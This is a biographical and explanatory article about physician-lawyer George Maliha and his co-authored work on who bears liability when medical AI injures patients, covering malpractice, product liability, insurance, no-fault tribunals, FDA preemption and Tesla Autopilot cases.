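# George Maliha: physician, lawyer and author on liability for medical AI

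## Who is George Maliha, and what has his career been?

George Maliha is an American physician and lawyer, best known for a handful of articles on who should pay when an AI system injures someone, especially a patient. The longest is *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* by Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021), published in the *Milbank Quarterly*, a health policy journal. Two shorter articles presented the argument to general readers: *To Spur Growth in AI, We Need a New Approach* (2021) in the *Harvard Business Review* and *Who Is Liable When AI Kills?* (March 2023) in *Scientific American*. All three came out while he was a resident, a medical school graduate in supervised hospital training for a specialty.

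He has since moved into law. His law firm biography, *George Maliha M.D.*, lists him as an associate (a lawyer below partner) in the healthcare practice of Sidley Austin, a large US firm.

### Training in medicine and law

Maliha graduated from Princeton in 2013 with a bachelor of arts in molecular biology and a minor in public policy. He earned his law degree (J.D.) from Harvard in 2018 and his M.D. from the University of Pennsylvania ("Penn") in 2020. He graduated with honours from all three.

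Maliha received his medical degree only two years after his law degree. In the United States, a medical degree normally takes four years and a law degree three, so he cannot have done all of medical school after Harvard. He most likely interrupted medical school to study law, spending two years at Penn, three at Harvard and two more at Penn, which would exactly fill the seven years from 2013 to 2020. This is an inference, because the firm's biography gives only the years of his degrees.

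At Harvard he was co-editor-in-chief of the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, a student-run journal about statutes and lawmaking. He was also director of projects for the Harvard Law and Entrepreneurship Project, a student group that works with start-ups. He had a much smaller role at the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, a separate publication with a similar title, where he is one of the many editors listed below the senior editors in volume 39.

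### Residency and research at Penn

After his M.D., Maliha stayed in Philadelphia for a residency in internal medicine, the general medical care of adults, at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. The author's note to *Who Is Liable When AI Kills?* (2023) describes him as a third-year resident in March 2023. Such residencies usually last three years, so his probably ran from mid-2020 to mid-2023. He is board-certified in internal medicine, which means he has completed the training and passed the specialty's examination.

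Maliha was a "physician-researcher at Penn" in those years only in the sense that he was a resident who did research. The entry for Maliha and colleagues' article in MEDLINE, the US government's index of medical journals, lists him in Penn's medical school and its department of internal medicine, with no title. When PC3I, Penn's centre for innovation in cancer care, publicised the same article, it described Ravi Parikh as faculty and named Maliha only as Parikh's co-author. *SCOTUS Decision Could Threaten Access to Dialysis*, a blog post for Penn's Leonard Davis Institute of Health Economics (LDI), lists him as "Resident, Internal Medicine" and a co-author as an assistant professor. Neither the institute's blog posts nor the firm's biography mentions a fellowship at the institute or a faculty post anywhere at Penn.

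That post came out of his other line of research, on how the United States pays for dialysis. It summarises an article that Maliha published with Joel Glickman and Matthew McCoy in the *Journal of the American Society of Nephrology* in August 2022.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. In 1972 Congress extended it to most people with end-stage renal disease, or permanent kidney failure, which is fatal without dialysis or a transplant. Medicare pays dialysis centres less than private insurers do, and the centres depend on the difference. The Medicare Secondary Payer Act of 1981 therefore lets patients who have private insurance keep it for up to 30 months before they move to Medicare. During those months a private plan may not "differentiate" between patients with kidney failure and other patients, or take into account that the former qualify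 for Medicare.

The Supreme Court case concerned an employer's health plan at Marietta Memorial Hospital. The plan treated every dialysis provider as out of network and capped what it paid them at 87.5% of the Medicare rate. DaVita, a major dialysis company, sued. The court sided with the plan in 2022, ruling that the Act did not forbid poor coverage of dialysis so long as the same limits applied to everyone the plan insured. But the limits fall almost entirely on people whose kidneys have failed, because hardly anyone else needs long-term dialysis.

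Maliha and his co-authors worried that the ruling would lead patients facing higher deductibles and copayments to switch to Medicare sooner than Congress had intended. Dialysis centres would then lose months of higher payments and might merge into fewer, larger units in densely populated areas, leaving rural patients with further to travel. They based this forecast on incentives, within months of the ruling, and the post gives no figures on closures.

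They suggested three possible responses. Congress could overturn the court's reading of the Act, though they thought simple coverage mandates and cost caps would be contentious and too blunt. Medicare could use its existing payment programmes to support the small and rural units that the decision hurt. States could relax rules such as certificates of need, the permits that many of them require before a health facility opens or expands. The AI articles follow much the same structure, moving from a legal rule to its effect on who is willing to provide care, and then to remedies at several levels of government.

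### Practice at Sidley

Maliha's biography was on Sidley's website by July 2024. It gives no start date, but if his residency ended on the usual schedule, he joined the firm in the preceding year. He is admitted to practice in Texas and the District of Columbia and before the US Patent and Trademark Office, which requires patent practitioners to have a scientific or technical background.

According to Sidley, Maliha works on healthcare and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation for life sciences companies and healthcare providers. Much of this work is fraud and abuse law, which regulates payments connected to federally funded care. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay for referrals of patients whose care a federal programme covers. The Stark Law limits when doctors can refer Medicare patients for certain services to businesses in which they or their families have a financial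 interest. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly bills the government falsely can owe several times the amount. A hospital that overpays a referring doctor for consulting may violate all three laws.

He also advises on reimbursement and drug pricing, including Medicare and Medicaid coverage, the price reports that drug makers must file with the government, and the 340B programme, under which manufacturers sell outpatient drugs at a discount to certain hospitals and clinics. He sets up compliance programmes inside companies to help them find problems before prosecutors do.

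Maliha also works on transactions. The firm lists the bankruptcy of Prospect Medical Holdings, which entered Chapter 11, the US procedure for reorganising a company under court protection, with more than $2.3 billion in outstanding funded debt. It was among the largest such cases filed in 2025. The firm also lists the $18.3 billion deal to take Hologic private. Hologic makes diagnostic and imaging products for women's health, and Sidley acted for the investor GIC. The biography does not specify what Maliha did on either matter. In deals like these, a regulatory lawyer typically examines the licences and billing practices of the business changing hands.

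The areas listed do not include malpractice or product liability. The closest overlap with his articles is FDA regulation, because federal rules on drugs and devices can sometimes displace injury claims under state law. The biography mentions AI only as something he researched during residency, and it lists no publications on the subject from his time at the firm.

### Malpractice, the standard of care and product liability

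Readers of his articles need some familiarity with injury law, which one example can provide. Suppose a patient arrives in an emergency department with headaches and blurred vision. The physician photographs the back of the eye and runs the image through an AI system, which classifies it as normal. The physician accepts the result and sends the patient home. The patient actually has papilledema, a swelling at the back of the eye, and goes blind before anyone finds it. The Scientific American essay uses a similar missed papilledema to argue that the blame should not fall on the doctor by default.

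The patient's first option is to sue the physician for medical malpractice, a claim that a clinician injured a patient through negligence. The patient has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care, which is what a competent professional would have done in the same clinical situation, and that this caused the blindness. Proving a bad outcome or a software error is not enough. The parties usually dispute the standard of care through expert witnesses, other doctors who testify about normal practice.

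In court, the two sides would argue about what a competent emergency physician would do with that patient and that reading. A physician who relied on the software has a good defence if most would have done the same, even though the patient is blind, but a weak one if most would have ordered a brain scan or called an ophthalmologist whatever the software reported. The essay leans towards the physician because papilledema is hard to diagnose without an ophthalmologist's examination. That difficulty can also help the patient, since a careful doctor might hesitate to rule out a condition from a single automated reading when confirming it normally takes brain imaging and tests of visual acuity.

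The standard also changes with what the profession does. Maliha and his co-authors note in Penn LDI's *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Liability*, a blog post on their *Milbank Quarterly* article, that doctors and their professional societies can therefore change it by changing how they practise. Relying on the software might be careless in the year it comes out but routine five years later.

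The patient's other main option is to sue the company that made the software under product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. The dispute is then about the product rather than the doctor's conduct. The patient might argue that the design was defective, for example because the developer trained the system on too few images of early swelling, or that the warnings were inadequate because nobody told hospitals that the system performed badly on photographs from their type of camera. A product can also have a manufacturing defect, which means it departs from what its maker intended. That idea comes from factories but can apply to code. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives the example of software for reading MRI scans. The maker promises customers that the algorithm will learn from radiologists'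 independent reviews, but by oversight never builds in the feature. A customer could claim both a manufacturing defect and misrepresentation.

Product claims appeal to injured patients because some carry strict liability, which means that the patient need not prove that the company was careless. But courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a "product", especially if it only informs or advises, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's report for 2026. The system in the example is advisory, since it gives a reading and a physician decides what to do with it. Plaintiffs have a better chance if they argue that the software is part of a device, such as the camera that took the picture, or that the company marketed the software as influencing clinical outcomes.

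The hospital may also be a defendant. A chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), edited by Barry Solaiman and I. Glenn Cohen, includes institutions, clinicians and developers among the parties that may be liable. The patient might argue, for instance, that the hospital bought the system without checking how well it worked on the hospital's own patients. But the patient would generally have to prove carelessness, as in an ordinary negligence suit against the developer. If the physician met the standard of care and the court does not regard the software as a product, the patient has to find someone else who was negligent or go without compensation.

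## How did he come to write about medical AI, and with whom?

Maliha does not seem to have explained in public why he took up medical AI. The nearest thing to an explanation is the author's note to his *Scientific American* essay, which describes him as a resident who "researches the legal regulation of AI and other health care innovations". Anything more has to be inferred from his training, the dates and the people he worked with.

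By 2020 he had degrees in both law and medicine, a rare combination that suits the study of liability for medical AI, where the legal answer depends on what doctors do. The *Milbank Quarterly* article came out online on 6 April 2021, probably within a year of the start of his residency. Journals usually take months to review an article, so the four authors had probably started on it by the end of 2020.

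Maliha had links to both the Penn and Harvard members of the group. The MEDLINE entry for Maliha and colleagues lists him and Ravi Parikh in Penn's internal medicine department. Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen worked at the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law research centre at Harvard Law School, where Maliha had been a student until 2018. He may have met Cohen there, but Sidley's biography mentions no course or project at the centre. Parikh could equally have introduced them.

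### Ravi Parikh

Parikh is an oncologist with a master's degree in public policy. When the first joint article appeared, he worked at Penn's medical school, its centre for cancer care innovation and the city's veterans' hospital. According to his Penn LDI profile, he was also an assistant professor and directed the cancer centre's AI programme. He ran the Human-Algorithm Collaboration Lab, which develops and tests AI decision support for cancer care. This software offers a prediction or recommendation and leaves the choice to the clinician. Most of the liability questions in the joint articles arise from the kind of tool Parikh built.

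Parikh left for Emory University in Atlanta in September 2024, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Parikh named new medical director*. He is now an associate professor there, treats cancers of the urinary and male reproductive organs, and runs the data and technology facility that Winship's research groups share. He is also an associate director of a centre at Penn's medical school, according to The Parity Center's *Ravi Parikh, MD, MPP, FACP*.

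One of his later studies, done with Marilyn Schapira of Penn, tested how best to show an AI system's output to doctors. The researchers gave physicians written cases and randomly assigned each physician a style of presentation. In a post that OncoDaily's *What's the Best Way to Present AI Clinical Decision Support Outputs?* reproduces, Parikh reported that the presentation affected the physicians' accuracy but had little influence on their decisions. This weakens the case for trying to prevent injuries through better displays alone, though doctors may behave differently with real patients.

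He has also helped develop an AI tool that translates the results of clinical trials to real-world populations, which he discussed on Clinical Research News' podcast *The Scope of Things* (2025). Oncology trials have long tended to enrol younger and fitter patients than those who later take the drug, so a drug may help patients in an ordinary clinic less than it helped those in the trial.

### Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen

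Gerke and Cohen had backgrounds in law and had published on the same question before the joint article. Cohen was a Harvard law professor and a member of the Petrie-Flom Center. On the center's podcast, which he hosts, he introduces himself as the center's faculty director and the law school's deputy dean.

Gerke has since moved to the University of Illinois, where she is an associate professor of law, according to Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). She probably held a post at Penn State in between, because Penn State Dickinson Law's online repository lists *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) among its faculty's works, and neither of her co-authors taught there.

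That article is the direct forerunner of the one Maliha co-wrote. Its first author, W. Nicholson Price II, is a law professor at the University of Michigan. The two-page article appeared in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, and a grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation supported the work.

### The 2019 article on physicians' liability

Price, Gerke and Cohen asked when a physician who uses medical AI would be liable for an injury. Courts had decided almost no cases on this question, so the three reasoned from general malpractice law. They considered eight scenarios, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard or non-standard care, whether its advice is right, and whether the physician follows it.

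The article mentions an AI that recommends a higher dose of a drug than a physician would. Suppose that some patients do better on a higher dose than the standard one, and that for each patient one of the two doses works and the other causes injury.

| AI recommends | Its advice is | Physician | Dose given | Result | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Standard | No injury | No |
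| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Higher | Injury | Probably |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Standard | Injury | Probably not |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Higher | No injury | No |
| Higher dose | Right | Follows | Higher | No injury | No |
| Higher dose | Right | Rejects | Standard | Injury | Probably not |
| Higher dose | Wrong | Follows | Higher | Injury | Probably |
| Higher dose | Wrong | Rejects | Standard | No injury | No |

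Four of the eight cases end in injury, and the physician is probably liable in the two where the patient received the higher dose. The AI's advice makes no difference to the legal result. A physician who gives the standard dose is not liable even after rejecting a correct recommendation, and one who injures a patient with the higher dose is probably liable even if the AI recommended it.

A physician at the bedside does not know whether the AI's advice is right. When the AI recommends the standard dose, following it carries no legal risk. When it recommends the higher dose, following it carries some risk and rejecting it carries none. So a physician who cares only about avoiding a lawsuit will accept the AI's advice when it matches accepted practice and ignore it otherwise. In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley quotes the article's description of the legally safest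 use of AI, "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes".

This harms patients, and the harm grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI recommends the higher dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A physician who follows it every time injures 10 people and could face 10 malpractice claims with a good chance of success, while one who always gives the standard dose injures 90 people and has a good defence if any of them sue.

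Real decisions are more complicated than the model. Both doses might help a little, the patient may be unable to prove that the choice of dose caused the harm, and physicians care about more than lawsuits. The model includes only one incentive and shows the direction of its effect but not the size.

The incentive can also change along with the standard of care. MedTech Dive, a medical-device news site, highlighted two changes foreseen in the article. Relying on an AI could become a defence for a physician who gave non-standard care, and physicians might later even be liable for failing to follow a correct but non-standard AI recommendation.

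Following an AI's advice is likely to become a defence to malpractice long before ignoring it becomes malpractice. Many US courts accept a practice if a respectable minority of the profession follows it, even when most doctors do something else. Once enough doctors rely on a given AI, a physician who followed it can invoke that rule, but the rule also protects those who stay with the older practice.

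Jurors may already be more forgiving than the table suggests. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 lay people short cases in which a patient came to harm. The participants mostly thought that a physician who followed an AI's non-standard advice had acted reasonably, but were more divided over physicians who rejected such advice. These views may have little effect in practice, since most malpractice cases never reach a jury, and jurors in the rest also hear from expert witnesses. The law still affects how doctors use AI. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) pointed out in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* that doctors whom the law shields will be more willing to rely on AI even when its advice is counterintuitive, while doctors who face liability for departing from standard practice will adopt it more slowly.

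### From the physician to the hospital and the developer

The 2019 article addressed physicians and worked within existing law. It advised them to learn when an algorithm applies and how far to trust it, to push their professional societies to evaluate algorithms, to press hospitals to vet products before buying them, and to ask their malpractice insurers what they cover. It also acknowledged that physicians' liability was "only one piece of a larger ecosystem", in which hospitals, AI makers and perhaps insurers could also be liable.

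The 2021 article was about that ecosystem. AI was reaching clinics by then, and the FDA had approved or cleared more than 40 AI-based devices between 2017 and 2019. In the opening paragraphs, which PC3I reprinted, Maliha and his co-authors wrote that concern about liability had so far "focused on physician malpractice" and that a physician's liability could not be separated from that of health systems and manufacturers. They also looked beyond compensation. Who bears liability affects whether an injured patient gets any money, and from whom, but also whether developers and hospitals introduce a useful algorithm at all.

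In the dosing example, two of the injured patients in the table have no good claim against their physician. The wider question helps with the first, who received the standard dose because the AI wrongly recommended it and might still have a claim against the developer or the hospital. It helps little with the second, who received the standard dose because the physician rejected correct advice, since the AI worked and the hospital supplied a good tool. Changing that result would mean changing the standard of care or compensating patients without proof of fault, and the 2021 article discusses both.

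Parikh argues for looking beyond the physician in an interview for *Malfunction, Malpractice?*, an undated episode of the Petrie-Flom Center podcast that Cohen hosts. Maliha does not take part. Parikh starts with a decision made without AI, whether to give a stroke patient a clot-busting drug. The clinician alone makes that decision, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for departing from the standard of care. When an algorithm is involved, other people have made choices before the clinician sees the patient. Its designers chose the training data, and the health system often decided to deploy it, sometimes without the clinician's knowledge.

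His example is a model trained on 65-year-olds in a nursing home to predict heart attacks. A New York health system then uses it on mostly younger and healthier people, and it produces false alarms and overdiagnosis. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model flags 90% of the people who will have a heart attack and 10% of those who will not. If 200 of 1,000 nursing home residents will have one, the model correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 80, so about seven in ten alarms are right. If only 10 of 1,000 younger patients will have one, the same model correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 99, so about one alarm in twelve is right. A doctor who sees one alarm at a time has little chance of noticing the problem, but the health system could have found it by testing the model on its own patients first.

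Parikh still assigns clinicians some responsibility, because they often make the final decision and can misuse a sound tool, for instance by using a heart attack score to judge the risk of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. But he says he knows of no malpractice policy that clearly sets out what happens after an AI error, which makes the 2019 advice to check with one's insurer less useful.

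He is least sure about black-box algorithms, where nobody can readily inspect how an input leads to an output. A court can examine the specifications of a drug or an ordinary device and the evidence behind it, but much of that information is missing for a black box. He doubts that the people who normally settle liability are equipped to judge such cases and suggests specialised tribunals for them, an idea also found in the 2021 article.

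Another guest, Michael Abramoff, proposes a clearer division of responsibility. Abramoff is an ophthalmologist who founded Digital Diagnostics, whose AI screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor reading the images. He argues that the maker should be liable for the accuracy of an autonomous system used according to its label, and says his company accepts this liability. A physician who overrides a correct result would remain responsible for doing so. This division works well when the machine makes the whole decision, but it does not settle the cases that concern Parikh, in which a doctor combines the software's output with other evidence and nobody can say afterwards which of them determined the decision.

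### What Gerke and Cohen have argued without Maliha

Cohen has since taken a more definite position. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024), he and Price argue for enterprise liability, under which a hospital would be broadly liable for negligent injuries anywhere in its system. One reason they give is contextual bias, meaning that medical AI can perform very differently from one place to another, as in Parikh's nursing home example. Their proposal is conditional on hospitals having access to the relevant information. Maliha is not an author of this proposal, and the 2021 article he co-wrote offers a range of options without choosing one party to bear the liability.

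Gerke has turned to asking surgeons directly about liability. Her team ran focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union for CLASSICA, a project under the EU's research programme, Medical Economics (2025) reported. A group that small can show how surgeons reason about the risk of being sued, but not how many of them would turn down good advice because of it. Her view of the law has changed little since 2019. She told the magazine that physicians and hospitals still carry the burden, and that the standard of care may still discourage doctors from following correct advice from an AI.

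## What do his articles on AI liability propose, and how well do the proposals hold up?

Maliha's fullest set of proposals is in the April 2021 *Milbank Quarterly* article. Its premise is that the liability of doctors, hospitals and developers is connected, so a rule aimed at one changes what the others build, buy and use. Maliha and colleagues thought the existing rules did not adequately encourage both safe use of medical AI and innovation in it.

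The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* illustrates the connection with a numerical example. At first, 150 injuries occur, and physicians, hospitals and developers each pay for 50. A new AI system then lets physicians blame the software for mistakes they used to be liable for, and hospitals pay the physicians' share as well as their own. If the system cuts injuries to 60, the hospitals pay for 40 and are better off. If it cuts them only to 90, the hospitals pay for 60 and have reason to refuse the system, even though it would prevent 60 injuries. On these assumptions, hospitals gain only if AI prevents more than half of all injuries.

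The authors' summary for Penn LDI describes four reforms, which policymakers can combine and adjust as the technology develops. All four can be tested against the earlier example of the emergency patient who goes blind after AI software misses papilledema, assuming a loss of $3 million.

### Changing the standard of care

The narrowest reform is to change the standard of care. Doctors can do this without legislation by changing how they practise. The authors cite the National Institutes of Health and radiology societies, which had together produced research agendas and a roadmap for AI in medical imaging.

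In the example, a guideline that lets emergency physicians rely on a normal reading would probably leave the patient with the $3 million cost, unless the hospital or the developer is liable. A guideline that also calls for a brain scan would probably shift the cost to the physician's malpractice insurer. Neither guideline changes what the developer owes. Maliha and his co-authors acknowledge that guidelines mostly affect physicians.

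According to the *Research Handbook*, Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau have argued that doctors who have to defer to software will lose the skill to catch its mistakes. An AI system's accuracy can also fall as patients and treatments change, and by then doctors may be unable to correct it. The *Research Handbook* answers that this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because the respectable-minority rule protects doctors who keep to older practice. But the rule doesn't help trainees who never acquire the skill.

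The profession may also be losing some of its control over the standard. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law are influential but not binding, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the restatement moves away from strict reliance on custom and encourages courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even when common practice falls short of them. Where courts follow it, societies that want to protect doctors who use AI would do better to publish evidence that a tool works than to start using it.

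### Insurance and indemnification

Insurance and indemnification cover more of the parties. Insurance spreads risk among policyholders, while indemnification lets two parties decide by contract which of them will bear a loss. Health systems, large practices and developers can arrange both without waiting for legislation. The authors suggest that state insurance regulators or healthcare groups could help by drafting standard terms for common situations.

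Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, give an example of a clause that makes the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for poor deployment or misuse. If the blinded patient won $3 million from the hospital, the hospital could recover it from the developer. But if the hospital had connected the software to a type of camera that the developer had ruled out, the hospital would pay.

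An indemnity only transfers existing liability, so it has no effect if the patient cannot prove negligence or a defective product. An indemnity from a start-up is also worth no more than the start-up can pay, so it makes sense for the contract to require minimum insurance, as Mello and Guha suggest.

Contracts can also leave doctors worse off. In *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), a cardiac screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licensing agreement gave physicians the final decision. Mello and Guha think hospitals can bargain for better terms because many developers are competing for their business. A small practice has less leverage, and Maliha and his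 co-authors expected these agreements to suit large organisations with legal resources.

### Special adjudication

For the most complex applications, especially black-box algorithms, the authors consider more drastic changes, including special adjudication. Their main precedent is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which largely shields manufacturers from lawsuits and pays injured people from a tax on vaccine doses. Florida and Virginia have programmes for certain neurological injuries to newborns, funded by levies on practitioners and hospitals. Legislators could set up an equivalent for radiology or pathology software, or for developers as a group.

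In the example, the patient would file a claim with the programme instead of suing. In a no-fault version, the patient would have to show that the software missed the swelling and that the miss led to blindness, but not that anyone was careless. The fund would pay, and everyone who uses such software would share the cost. If one $3 million injury occurred in every 300,000 scans, a levy of $10 a scan would cover it.

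The strongest objection is that this weakens deterrence. Injury law gives hospitals and developers a reason to be careful, and *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* treats it as one of the main safeguards once a product is in use. Under a flat levy, a developer whose software misses twice as many cases as its competitors' pays the same $10. The programme could charge more for software with a worse record, but it would then have to trace errors to particular products, which would bring back some of the disputes it exists to avoid.

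Individual payments may also be smaller. Suppose software errors blind ten patients, and under the current system two win $3 million each in court while eight get nothing. A fund with the same $6 million could pay all ten, but only $600,000 each, a fifth of what each has lost. Savings on legal fees would close part of the gap, but fully compensating all ten would take $30 million.

Missed diagnoses also fit the vaccine model poorly. A vaccine injury comes from the vaccine, but here the disease destroyed the patient's sight and the software failed to give warning. The tribunal would have to decide how much sight earlier treatment would have saved, which is hard to establish even when nobody has to prove fault. Specialist judges might do this better than a jury, which is close to the authors' argument that such tribunals can, at their best, concentrate on safety instead of technical points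 of law.

### Regulation that displaces injury claims

The fourth reform is regulation that replaces some or all liability. Legislators can do this by statute, and federal agencies can sometimes do it by rule, because federal requirements may preempt, or displace, injury claims under state law. In 2021 the authors noted that the FDA's work on clinical AI had not yet produced formal regulations that would preempt such claims, though its guidance might help define good industry practice.

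Whether a patient can sue the maker of a medical device depends heavily on how the device reached the market. The *Research Handbook* traces this rule to two Supreme Court cases. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let a patient sue over a failed pacemaker. The FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court blocked claims over a catheter that ruptured in a patient's artery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, which requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness.

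When the handbook appeared in 2024, almost all AI devices on the US market had 510(k) clearance, and only three had premarket approval. The law is unsettled for a third route, De Novo classification, which is for new devices of low or moderate risk. A Louisiana court considered the question in *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), which did not involve AI.

If the eye software has 510(k) clearance, the federal device statute probably does not stop the patient from suing the developer. If it has premarket approval, most claims about its safety will fail, and the patient bears the $3 million unless the doctor or hospital was negligent. Preemption protects developers at the expense of injured patients, unless it comes with a compensation fund. It can still benefit patients as a group if it leads developers to produce better evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the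 Net* (2025) describes a similar bargain, in which companies earn immunity by accepting outside audits and disclosing more about their systems.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues against relying on regulators in this way. An approval system works only if officials can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and experts disagree deeply about the risks of AI. Liability doesn't require such agreement, because a company pays for the injuries that actually occur. If it is right that its product is safe, it will pay little. Weil adds that a company has little reason to keep improving safety once its product is approved, whereas liability continues as long as the product is in use.

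His argument is weaker for imaging software than for AI in general. Regulators can test an eye-scanning system on photographs with known diagnoses and count its misses, so there is less to disagree about. Liability also deters developers only if injured people can win their cases. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries involving software, in medicine and elsewhere. They found that plaintiffs struggled when they could show that the software made an error but could not identify a specific design defect. Weil prefers strict liability partly because he expects negligence cases to ask only whether a developer followed established safety practices.

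The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the opposite view of lawsuits, objecting that they are slow and expensive, often give companies no timely guidance and victims no meaningful relief, and favour large firms that can afford them. Maliha and his co-authors share some of that concern but still want AI to be regulated. In the *Scientific American* essay, Maliha and Parikh write that regulators should keep some systems off the market until there are standards for testing or validating them. Under this approach, developers would give up some freedom to sell in return for protection from lawsuits.

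### From medicine to AI in general

In their *Harvard Business Review* article of July 2021, Maliha and colleagues applied the argument to AI as a whole. They warned that liability systems in the United States and other countries could not handle the risks of AI and would slow its adoption. They kept the four reforms and added a fifth, which was to change the default liability rules.

A default rule determines who pays unless the parties agree otherwise. According to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*, the American Medical Association favours a default rule under which developers of autonomous systems accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* sets out a matching rule for assistive tools, under which clinicians are liable because they can assess the patient independently. The eye software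 in the example is assistive, so the second rule would make the emergency physician liable for the $3 million, the result Maliha and Parikh criticise in their essay.

That essay, from March 2023, drops the proposals on the standard of care and default rules but keeps those on insurance, specialist courts and federal regulation. It also proposes a new role for insurers, who would test and validate AI systems before their policyholders used them, much as car insurers compare and test vehicles. In the example, the physician's insurer might have found that the software often missed early swelling and refused to cover its use. If the insurer had approved the software, it would pay for the physician's defence and for any damages within the policy's limits.

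The comparison with cars is imperfect because a car's crash rating holds wherever its owner drives, while medical AI can perform well in one hospital and badly in the next. Insurers also have little experience on which to base their prices. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that there had been no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. Some insurers were adding terms that often limited cover to FDA-approved uses, which relies on the regulator's judgment and adds no independent test. The *Research Handbook* suggests a more hopeful possibility, that insurers could become a partly independent check if hospitals needed a good evaluation to get cover.

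The essay also conflates two properties of AI. Maliha and Parikh describe AI as "constantly self-learning" and as a black box, but a developer can lock a model so that it stops changing after release and still be unable to explain its outputs. An insurer can usefully test a locked model once at each hospital, but a model that keeps learning needs repeated testing.

### Does liability stop with the user?

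In the essay, Maliha and Parikh based their case for reform on a factual claim, that inquiries into liability "usually start—and stop—with the person who uses the algorithm". They opened with a crash in Gardena, California, in December 2019. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. They wrote that a California jury might soon have to decide who was responsible.

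The driver pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, so no jury decided the criminal case. He received two years' probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*, and had to pay $23,000 in restitution, Fortune (2023) reported. A criminal trial of the driver could not have settled what Tesla owed the families, who had sued both of them separately. Tesla settled in September 2025 on confidential terms, Carrier Management (2025) reported, while the case against the driver and some other defendants was due to continue. Liability extended beyond the driver, but the settlement does not show how a jury would have divided the blame.

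In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019 the driver went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph on Autopilot while reaching for his dropped phone. He hit a parked SUV, killing a 22-year-old woman standing beside it and severely injuring her boyfriend. The driver settled before a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the damages against Tesla were $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

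The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla's appeal was still pending in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The case also differs from earlier ones, since Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). The essay's claim was more accurate when it was published than it is now.

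*Benavides* also weakens the essay's claim that the liability system is "completely unprepared for AI". The jury used existing product liability law to split responsibility between a careless driver and a manufacturer. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, which supports the authors' interest in faster tribunals.

Maliha and Parikh doubted that more testing before launch could prevent every Tesla accident, but manufacturers can also make other changes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, and others had long urged Tesla to limit Autopilot to freeways and to monitor drivers better, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). A freeway limit might have prevented both crashes. The appeal now concerns, in part, how far courts should push companies towards such changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's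 *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief that urges the court to reject any duty to adopt non-standard safety features.

The claim about users fits medicine better than driving. A car is plainly a product, but courts hesitate to call advisory software one. In *Sampson*, the physicians still faced trial after the court dismissed the negligence claim against the developer. But in *Lowe v. Cerner*, which Mello and Guha also discuss, a court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface had misled doctors into believing they had scheduled medication. Srivastava still thought in 2025 that physicians bore the biggest risk. Most of the surgeons in Gerke's focus groups doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect, and some wanted manufacturers to share liability when a surgeon had followed the AI's instructions properly.
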